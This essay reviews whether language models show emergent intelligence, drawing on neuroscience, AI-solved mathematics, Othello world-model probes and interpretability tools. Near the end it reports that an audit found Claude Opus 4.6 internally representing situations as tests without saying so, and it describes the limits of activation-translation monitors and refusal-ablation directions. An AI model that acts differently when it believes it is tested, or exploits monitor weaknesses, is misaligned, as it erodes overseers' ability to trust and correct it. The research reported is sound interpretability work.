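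Their most direct evidence that a coarse description can change a brain comes from experiments in which monkeys and people learned pairs of arbitrary symbols. The subjects had to work out which of two sets of pairs, or contexts, applied. Suppose a circle goes with A and a star with B in one context, and the other way round in the second. Someone who has grasped that the pairs switch together needs only one surprise with the circle to know that the star has switched too, while someone who has memorised four separate pairs still has to find out about the star.

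The two strategies can produce different patterns of neural activity. In this simplified illustration, each number is the activity of one neuron:

| Situation | Structured activity | Rote activity |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, context 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Circle, context 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Star, context 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Star, context 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

In the structured version, the second neuron indicates the context whichever symbol appears, so a rule for reading the context that is learned from trials with the circle also works for the star. In the rote version, the neurons that distinguish the contexts for the circle are silent for the star. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* reports that rote and structured strategies can perform equally well and that the geometry of activity in the prefrontal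 cortex can reveal the difference, which supports examining a system's internal activity.

In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024) recorded single neurons in the hippocampus and three other brain regions of neurosurgical patients. Krakauer and colleagues write that monkeys and humans can both acquire the structured geometry through long trial and error, but that humans can also acquire it within minutes from verbal instructions. They conclude that an effective theory made of psychological concepts can causally change a neural network. Courellis (2025) later found that the state of neurons that represent context, just after an instruction, predicts how much a person's performance suffers when the task switches.

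The experiment is good evidence that instructions can have the same effect as long training. It is less clear that this takes little learning, because the patients had already spent years learning the language the instructions were given in. Krakauer and colleagues add that nobody had yet demonstrated the same effect in a language model. A sentence of instruction routinely changes how such models behave without changing their weights, but this is again only outward behaviour. Researchers could compare a model's internal activity after an instruction with its activity after long training on the same task without one.

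### Open problems that models have settled

Mathematics is a fair test of the 2025 conclusion because Krakauer and colleagues used it to explain what capability lacks. They wrote that a gifted mathematician is much more like an analogy-making system than a vast collection of calculators.

By July 2026 a model had solved Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Steven Strogatz said in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that the solution joined two parts of mathematics in a way that hadn't really been tried before. OpenAI later announced solutions to ten open problems, including a lower bound in Ramsey theory that the mathematician Timothy Gowers had not necessarily expected to see in his lifetime. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone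 quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, Gowers said that nearly all the most celebrated results were counterexamples, but that models can also find difficult proofs.

In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released computer-checked proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a hard-to-prove conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. For a table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, both have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms when written out in full, but the determinant has a shortcut that takes only a few thousand multiplications. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that the new proofs establish that nobody can compute the permanent in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size.

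In December Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space and keeps lines through the origin straight. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions, two or more, it always maps at least one such line into itself. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must also map some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point, into itself. For example, the operator that turns the sequence (x₁, x₂, …) into (0, x₁, x₂, …) maps the subspace of sequences that begin with 0 into itself. Claude constructed an operator that has no such subspace.

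The proof is five pages long, according to Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026). *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the 3,753-line formal version passed three independent proof checkers. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation for human readers.

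### The dispute over what the results mean

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and 24 other Fields medallists, September 2026) accepts that AI could solve major problems in many fields, but calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Famous problems had been useful landmarks because their solutions usually brought new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false answers will interrupt this process. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, June 2026) had also named human understanding as the discipline's primary goal.

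In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, and that their idea of understanding has changed before, for example when they accepted computer-assisted proofs. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded output. He also asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain limited in other ways.

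The medallists were mainly defending human understanding, which is a separate matter from whether a model is intelligent. A model could understand its own proof very well while mathematicians learned nothing from it. But the medallists' account of how mathematics develops is relevant to Krakauer and colleagues' criterion. If a community usually spends years simplifying a human proof, the person who found it isn't responsible for all the simplicity of the final version.

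In March, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who wrote the 2025 argument with two others, told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that dealing with novelty requires models of the world and analogy, and that she didn't think language models could do this yet. In a podcast released in August, she discussed the unit distance result with Strogatz and called it creative to bring two unexpected things together and make them work. But she didn't know how much reasoning the model had generated, how many wrong paths it had taken, or how it had recognised the right one. She compared it with EURISKO, an early program that combined mathematical ideas by the hundred and left people to pick out the few interesting ones.

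Mitchell also warned against inferring competence from performance. A student who has memorised a solution may fail when the problem changes slightly, and a language model can write a coherent story but then give strange answers to questions about it. In one benchmark on scientific diagrams, an AI system did well without seeing the diagrams. She recalled that Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 did not lead to similar success in other fields. She still thinks today's systems contain "emergent computations", which are hard to find.

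Mitchell gave this interview before the autumn's results, which weaken the comparison with calculators. Radiolab's *Math Vs Machine* notes that in less than four years AI went from failing at basic arithmetic to solving problems that baffle leading mathematicians. Calculators, by contrast, do arithmetic perfectly but produce no new ideas. There is now much more reason to expect intelligence in language models than Krakauer and colleagues saw in 2025. But a list of solved problems cannot meet their stricter requirement, which is evidence that the model solves problems using a few reusable internal concepts.

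### Whether economy belongs in the definition

It is also debatable whether that requirement should include economy. Without it, an enormous table of questions and answers would count as intelligent. But the example of ten-digit sums shows that no real machine could hold such a table for a broad range of problems. A limited system that handles a broad range must already be economical to some degree, so the definition may not need to mention economy separately.

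"Less" can also mean fewer concepts, less time or less energy. The rules of chess use few concepts, but working out perfect play from them would take an impossible amount of computation. A large book of stored openings is much longer, but a player can look up a move in it almost at once. Krakauer and colleagues want all three kinds of saving, but they don't say how to weigh one against another.

They link the value of compact solutions to humans being a "cognitively limited species". A being with a far larger memory might solve the same problems with many more concepts, and it would be odd to call it less intelligent just for that. Reuse is a better candidate for defining intelligence, because a concept that helped with ten problems and can be adapted to an eleventh affects what the system can do next. Researchers can test this with new problems. Energy use is a better measure of how efficient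 an intelligent system is than of whether it is intelligent.

### Holding people to the same standard

Krakauer and colleagues accept that brains are also knowledge-in systems, so human performance shouldn't be enough to establish emergent intelligence. Yet they call such intelligence "clearly a feature of human reasoning". Much of their evidence is outward behaviour: people explain one another's actions through beliefs and desires, and teach each other with a few words. The recordings of neurons meet the stricter standard, but they concern pairs of symbols, not the inverse square law.

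Models and people should also be judged equally on what went into producing them. If training on vast amounts of text counts against a model, then evolution, culture and years of schooling should count against a person. Krakauer and colleagues argue that the more information about the world a language model's training text already contains, the weaker the claims of emergence in that model become. The same reasoning would apply to a student who learned physics from textbooks. They do acknowledge that nothing has selected language models for efficiency the way evolution has selected brains.

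It is reasonable to start out more confident that other people are intelligent than that models are, because other people have brains like ours and we seem to know how we reason. But Mitchell agreed with Strogatz that human intelligence is also a black box in many ways. Internal evidence may even be easier to get for models, because experimenters can record every activation in a network whose weights they hold, while recordings from patients cover only a tiny share of the brain. A fair comparison would use the same altered problems and the same kinds of internal measurement for people and models.

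### A short proof after a long search

The five-page proof seems to be a clear case of doing more with less. But a short result can come from very different methods. To factor 8,051, one can divide it by each prime number in turn and succeed at the twenty-third, 83. Or one can notice that

8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

Both methods give the same short answer, which anyone can check by multiplying. Only the second uses the difference of two squares, an idea that is useful throughout algebra. The length of the answer therefore doesn't show how someone found it.

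The length of a proof also depends on what the reader already knows. Five pages are enough for a specialist, while the formal version takes thousands of lines. The checkers traced its theorems back to about 56,000 definitions, theorems and other items, most of them from an existing library. The proof is short if we take as given the many concepts that people had already developed, though the same is true of proofs by human mathematicians.

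A system that relies on a vast search may still be using compression, because a blind search would have been hopeless. Suppose a proof requires 100 choices between two plausible steps, and only one sequence of choices works. Guessing at random would take 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, attempts on average. If the system picks the right step 90 per cent of the time, it needs about 38,000 attempts, and at 95 per cent it needs about 170. A proof checker can't replace this guidance, because it can confirm that a step is valid but not that it is useful.

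So we could learn something from the number of attempts about how well the model's knowledge guided it, which is why Mitchell's question about wrong paths matters. But we couldn't learn what that guidance consists of. A 90 per cent success rate might come from a few general ideas or from a huge collection of specialised habits, and only the first would be "less is more". One test would be to give the model related problems with and without the new proof in its prompt. If the proof greatly shortened the search, even on problems where the model can't just copy its steps, the model would be reusing the idea behind it.

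## Evidence from inside neural networks

To find out whether a network solves problems with a few reusable variables, researchers have to look at its activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input, and not just at which problems it solves. They can record these numbers, and they can also change any of them and run the network again.

### Jumps in test scores

The debate about emergence in language models began with test scores. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it, large ones have it, and extrapolating from the small ones would not have predicted it. Three-digit addition, where accuracy jumps to 80 per cent as described earlier, became a standard example. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many such jumps come from the choice of metric.

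Neither result settles whether anything new formed inside the models. A jump in scores may come from the scoring rule alone, and a smooth curve doesn't rule out a reorganisation. In the simplest theory of magnets, for example, the spins reorganise as the magnet cools through its critical temperature, but the magnetisation grows from zero without a jump.

Krakauer and colleagues add that the comparison with phase transitions is loose, because temperature is a single quantity, whereas the "scale" of a language model covers billions of interdependent weights and an enormous amount of text. They also mention a rival explanation, which is that larger models are better at using examples in a prompt and at following instructions. That would improve many scores at once without a separate reorganisation for each ability.

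### Whether a network uses a variable

Researchers usually look for a variable inside a network by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the variable from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. A powerful probe may also calculate the variable itself, just as the digits of π come from the map applied to a rock and not from the rock.

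Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that, without the right controls, probes and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. They compare this to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested.

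A stronger test is to change the variable and see what happens. Atticus Geiger and colleagues, in work published in 2025, base such tests on causal abstraction, the requirement that interventions on a detailed model match interventions on a simple one. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we suspect that it adds the first two before it adds the third. We run it on 1, 2 and 3 and then on 4, 5 and 6. We then repeat the first run, but replace the activations that supposedly hold the sum of the first two numbers with those from the second run. The possible results mean different things:

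- An output of 12, which is 9 + 3, is what the hypothesis predicts.
- An output of 6 means that the network didn't use those activations for the sum, even if a probe can read the sum from them.
- An output of 15 suggests that they held the whole answer.

The test can also show screening off. If we take the activations from a run on 2, 7 and 6, the output should again be 12, because the network should add the third number to 9 however that 9 came about. The share of correct predictions over many such swaps measures how good the simple description is. Researchers still have to limit how complicated the map from activations to variables may be, because otherwise the problem of the rock returns.

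### A board that nobody described

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a game on an eight-by-eight board. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves to predict a legal next move. The model's input was only lists of squares, such as A4, with no information that there was a board or that A4 is next to B4.

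The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that it had not memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on no games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy made illegal predictions 0.02 per cent of the time.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong on 1.7 per cent of squares, while the same kind of probe on a network with random weights was wrong on about 26 per cent, so the result passes the dead-salmon control. But only nonlinear probes worked. Linear probes, which take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares.

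The linear probes failed because they were looking for the wrong variables. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Write c = 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and t = 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The network's variable is

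m = c × t,

which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". To recover the colour, a probe would have to multiply m by t, and a weighted sum can't do that. It can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53 per cent of the total. If it then guesses the colour of the rest, it gets about 76 per cent right overall. Linear probes for black and white reached about 75 per cent in Nanda and colleagues' tests, and linear probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.6 per cent.

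This is a change of variables, like replacing the positions of two masses with their sum and difference. It also simplifies the rules, because a move is legal if a line of "yours" discs ends in a "mine" disc, whichever colour is playing.

Interventions show that the network uses its encoded board to predict moves. Li and colleagues changed the activations in a thousand positions until the probe's output showed that one disc had switched colour. They compared the network's predicted moves with those that would be legal on the altered board. The average number of errors per position was 0.12 with the intervention and 2.68 without it. The average was 0.06 on altered boards that no legal game could reach, which can't have appeared in training. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. Flipping a disc left an average of 0.10 errors, and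 erasing one left 0.02.

### The bag of heuristics

Krakauer and colleagues thought there was only weak evidence that this internal board causes the predictions. That is hard to reconcile with the interventions, although the board does not fully explain the predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the network often computes the correct moves in an earlier layer than the one where its board is complete. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut that doesn't need the complete board may be enough. Altering the board in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use several methods in parallel.

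Krakauer and colleagues also report a more serious objection, that the model of the board may be only a large "bag of heuristics". One unit, for example, becomes active when A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it is sometimes wrong, so later layers have to correct it. Many other units each recognise a few of the 1,036 disc patterns that make a particular move legal.

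The network's design helps explain this. It has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't update the board one move at a time, as a person would. It has to reconstruct the board from the whole list of moves at every turn.

The objection concerns how the network calculates the board and the moves, not whether it uses the board as a variable. A macro variable can be simple even when the map that defines it is long, as with the magnet that settles into a particular jumble of spins. The internal board approximately meets the screening-off condition, since changing it is usually enough to change the predicted moves in the right way. It also meets the requirement for a useful change of variables, but it does not show the economy that Krakauer and colleagues associate with intelligence.

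Closure is less straightforward. In Othello, the current board, the player to move and the next move determine the next board, so the game's rule is closed. The network instead reconstructs each board accurately from the list of moves, without using the previous board to produce the next.

Later work suggests the result isn't peculiar to one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models and found that the models formed very similar features of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites evidence that a linear representation of the board appears even in a network with a single layer and becomes clearer in deeper ones. The representation may have more structure than 64 separate probes can reveal, since a square ("A4") and its owner ("mine") are different concepts that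 combine. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) finds that the directions for different squares and owners have common structure.

### Addition on a circle

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out the complete method that a simpler, one-layer network had learned for adding modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol.

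It had learned to treat the numbers as angles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), which is a point on a circle, and does the same for b. It then combines them by the usual rule for adding angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

with a similar rule for the sine. Finally it gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

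With k = 1 alone, the method would be fragile, because an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998 out of 1. The network therefore adds the scores from several values of k. With k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, for example, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

Cosines and sines of this kind are Fourier variables, which physicists also use to describe the displacements of atoms in a crystal as waves. They meet Franklin and Knox's criterion at least as well as the two masses on springs do. Ten numbers replace a table of 12,769 sums, and they explain why the network gets pairs right that were not in its training data. Interventions also support this explanation. Removing the few frequencies the network relies on ruins its answers, while removing the others does no harm.

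The network also shows that a sudden jump in accuracy can hide gradual change. For a long time it answered the training examples correctly and failed on nearly all others, and then its accuracy on the others rose sharply. The Fourier method had been growing gradually before the jump, but accuracy rose late because the network was still losing the memorised answers that interfered with it. The example is limited because the network is small and mathematicians already knew the right variables for its task, whereas nobody knows them for a task like writing an essay.

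### Structure that appears during training

BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, is a case between the two. Angelica Chen and colleagues trained it and tracked its attention heads, the components that determine which other words affect how the model processes each word. During a brief period of training, some heads began to specialise in particular grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object. The model's errors fell steeply in the same period, and its scores on grammar tests rose soon afterwards.

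The timing alone shows only that these changes occur together. Chen and colleagues therefore also penalised the specialisation during training, and models that could not develop it did not acquire the grammatical abilities. But suppressing it only briefly produced a better final model, so the structure also competed with other useful ones.

Krakauer and colleagues regard a drop in loss that coincides with new syntactic structure as candidate evidence for emergence, and compare it to flocking, where a few collective variables come to describe many birds. Of the criteria for emergence, this case best meets reorganisation. The grammatical relations may not screen off the rest of the network's activity, because an attention head that tracks verbs and objects can also respond to much else.

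Krakauer and colleagues find Guth and Ménard's work on double descent more persuasive than scores alone. In double descent, a network's error on new data falls, rises, and then falls again as the network gets larger. This pattern alone is not evidence of emergence, since fitting a straight line to data can also produce it. But Guth and Ménard found that the peak in the error coincides with a change in the spectrum of the weights from exponential to scale-free. The spectrum describes how much the weights vary along each of many directions.

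For illustration, if each direction in an exponential spectrum has 10 per cent less variance than the one before, the first 50 directions hold over 99 per cent of the total. If the variance in a scale-free spectrum falls in proportion to 1/k, where k is a direction's rank, the first 50 of 1,000 directions hold only about 60 per cent, and there is no natural cutoff.

This is good evidence of reorganisation, because the weights on either side of the peak differ in kind, but much weaker evidence of a simpler description. If anything, a scale-free spectrum is harder to summarise with a few directions, although the directions may be more useful. The result also concerns a convolutional network, a design used mainly for images, and Krakauer and colleagues cited it in 2025 as work still in preparation.

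### One direction for a broad behaviour

Large language models have too many units for anyone to work out their complete method by hand, as was done for modular addition. Since 2025, many researchers have instead looked for a few directions in activation space that govern broad behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extracted a direction for each of 275 characters that a model can play. These directions vary mostly along a few dimensions, and an important one measures how close a character is to the usual helpful assistant. Training keeps a model only loosely at the assistant end of this dimension, so the model can drift away.

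*Where is the Mind?* (2026) notes that the same axis works on base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants. Pushing these models towards the assistant end makes helpful human characters and agreeable traits more common in their output. The axis therefore seems to build on something the models had already learned from human writing.

Such an axis resembles an order parameter, because one number summarises a pattern across thousands of activations and predicts many kinds of behaviour. But any 275 points fit into 274 dimensions, so the structure has to be low-dimensional compared with 274, not just with the full space of activations. It also depends on which characters the researchers chose. Finally, an order parameter such as magnetisation predicts its own future, which a direction that steers behaviour may not do. Researchers could test for this property,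 called closure, by checking whether a model's position on the axis early in a conversation predicts its later position as accurately as its full set of activations does.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) sets out two tests for whether a direction governs a behaviour, in this case a model's refusal to answer. If h is the list of activations and v a direction of length 1, the tests replace h with

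h + αv  or  h − (h·v)v.

The first shifts the activations by α along v and should produce the behaviour. The second removes their component along v and should suppress it.

The picture of one direction per concept may be too simple. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) cites evidence that some concepts need several dimensions, as a position on a circle does. It also cites a search that found hundreds of nearly perpendicular directions that all produced the same behaviour.

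A behaviour can depend on a single variable even when pushing the activations along any of hundreds of directions produces it. Suppose the behaviour depends only on how far the activations extend along one direction, w. We can choose 400 directions at right angles to one another so that each has a component of 0.05 along w. Pushing 20 units along any of them then moves the activations 1 unit along w, so all 400 pass the first test. But if the activations lie along w, removing one of the 400 directions reduces their extent along w by only 0.25 per cent, whereas removing w reduces it to zero. The second test, removal, can therefore identify the variable when the first cannot. If no single removal suppresses the behaviour, it probably depends on several variables.

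### Legible parts and readable summaries

Krakauer and colleagues (2025) quote a finding by Anthropic's researchers that a faithful description of a language model's mechanisms seems to need an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has since shifted from seeking a complete account of those mechanisms, which has proved difficult, to work that can soon help with safety. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

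Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding individual neurons. Cammarata's working hypothesis, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is that most of them have an understandable job. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent have one main job, if we count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also finds that neurons are rarely active, have short descriptions and behave predictably.

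Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons can also be used to steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need special training. Neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

None of this amounts to a higher level of description, because neurons are parts of the network. A model of this size has more than a million of them, so even a short description of each would add up to a long one. Cammarata's image networks are more relevant to coarse-graining. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller networks had one neuron for many kinds of car where the larger ones had a neuron for each kind. Networks with fewer units thus group the world more coarsely, as we would expect if their concepts are coarse-grainings that training fits to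 the number of units available.

The other approach is to summarise a model's activity without explaining how its parts produce it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe improvements to a "lens" that applies one linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model is using partway through a problem. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate activations into ordinary text. One copy of the language model describes a list of activations, and another tries to recover the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery.

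In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and other methods supported the finding. Lindsey reports that such translation is proving feasible and already helps Anthropic monitor its models, but that the tools are not reliable enough to be the main defence. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so a description could read well and still mislead.

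We can describe a gas at a higher level without a complete account of its molecules, so the difficulty of giving a complete account of a neural network doesn't count against a higher level there. But the Navier–Stokes equations describe how the gas's macrostate changes over time, while a translator only maps activations to descriptions. That map is also very complicated, because it is an entire language model, and the model could add content that isn't in the activations.

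Researchers could test the descriptions in the same way as the Othello board. They could replace a model's activations with those recovered from the text and see whether the model behaves as before. If it does, the text has kept the details that matter for that behaviour. They could then change one statement in the text, such as a statement that the situation is a test, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from the new text. To establish closure, they would also need to predict the next description from the present one and any new input, about as well as they could from the activations themselves.
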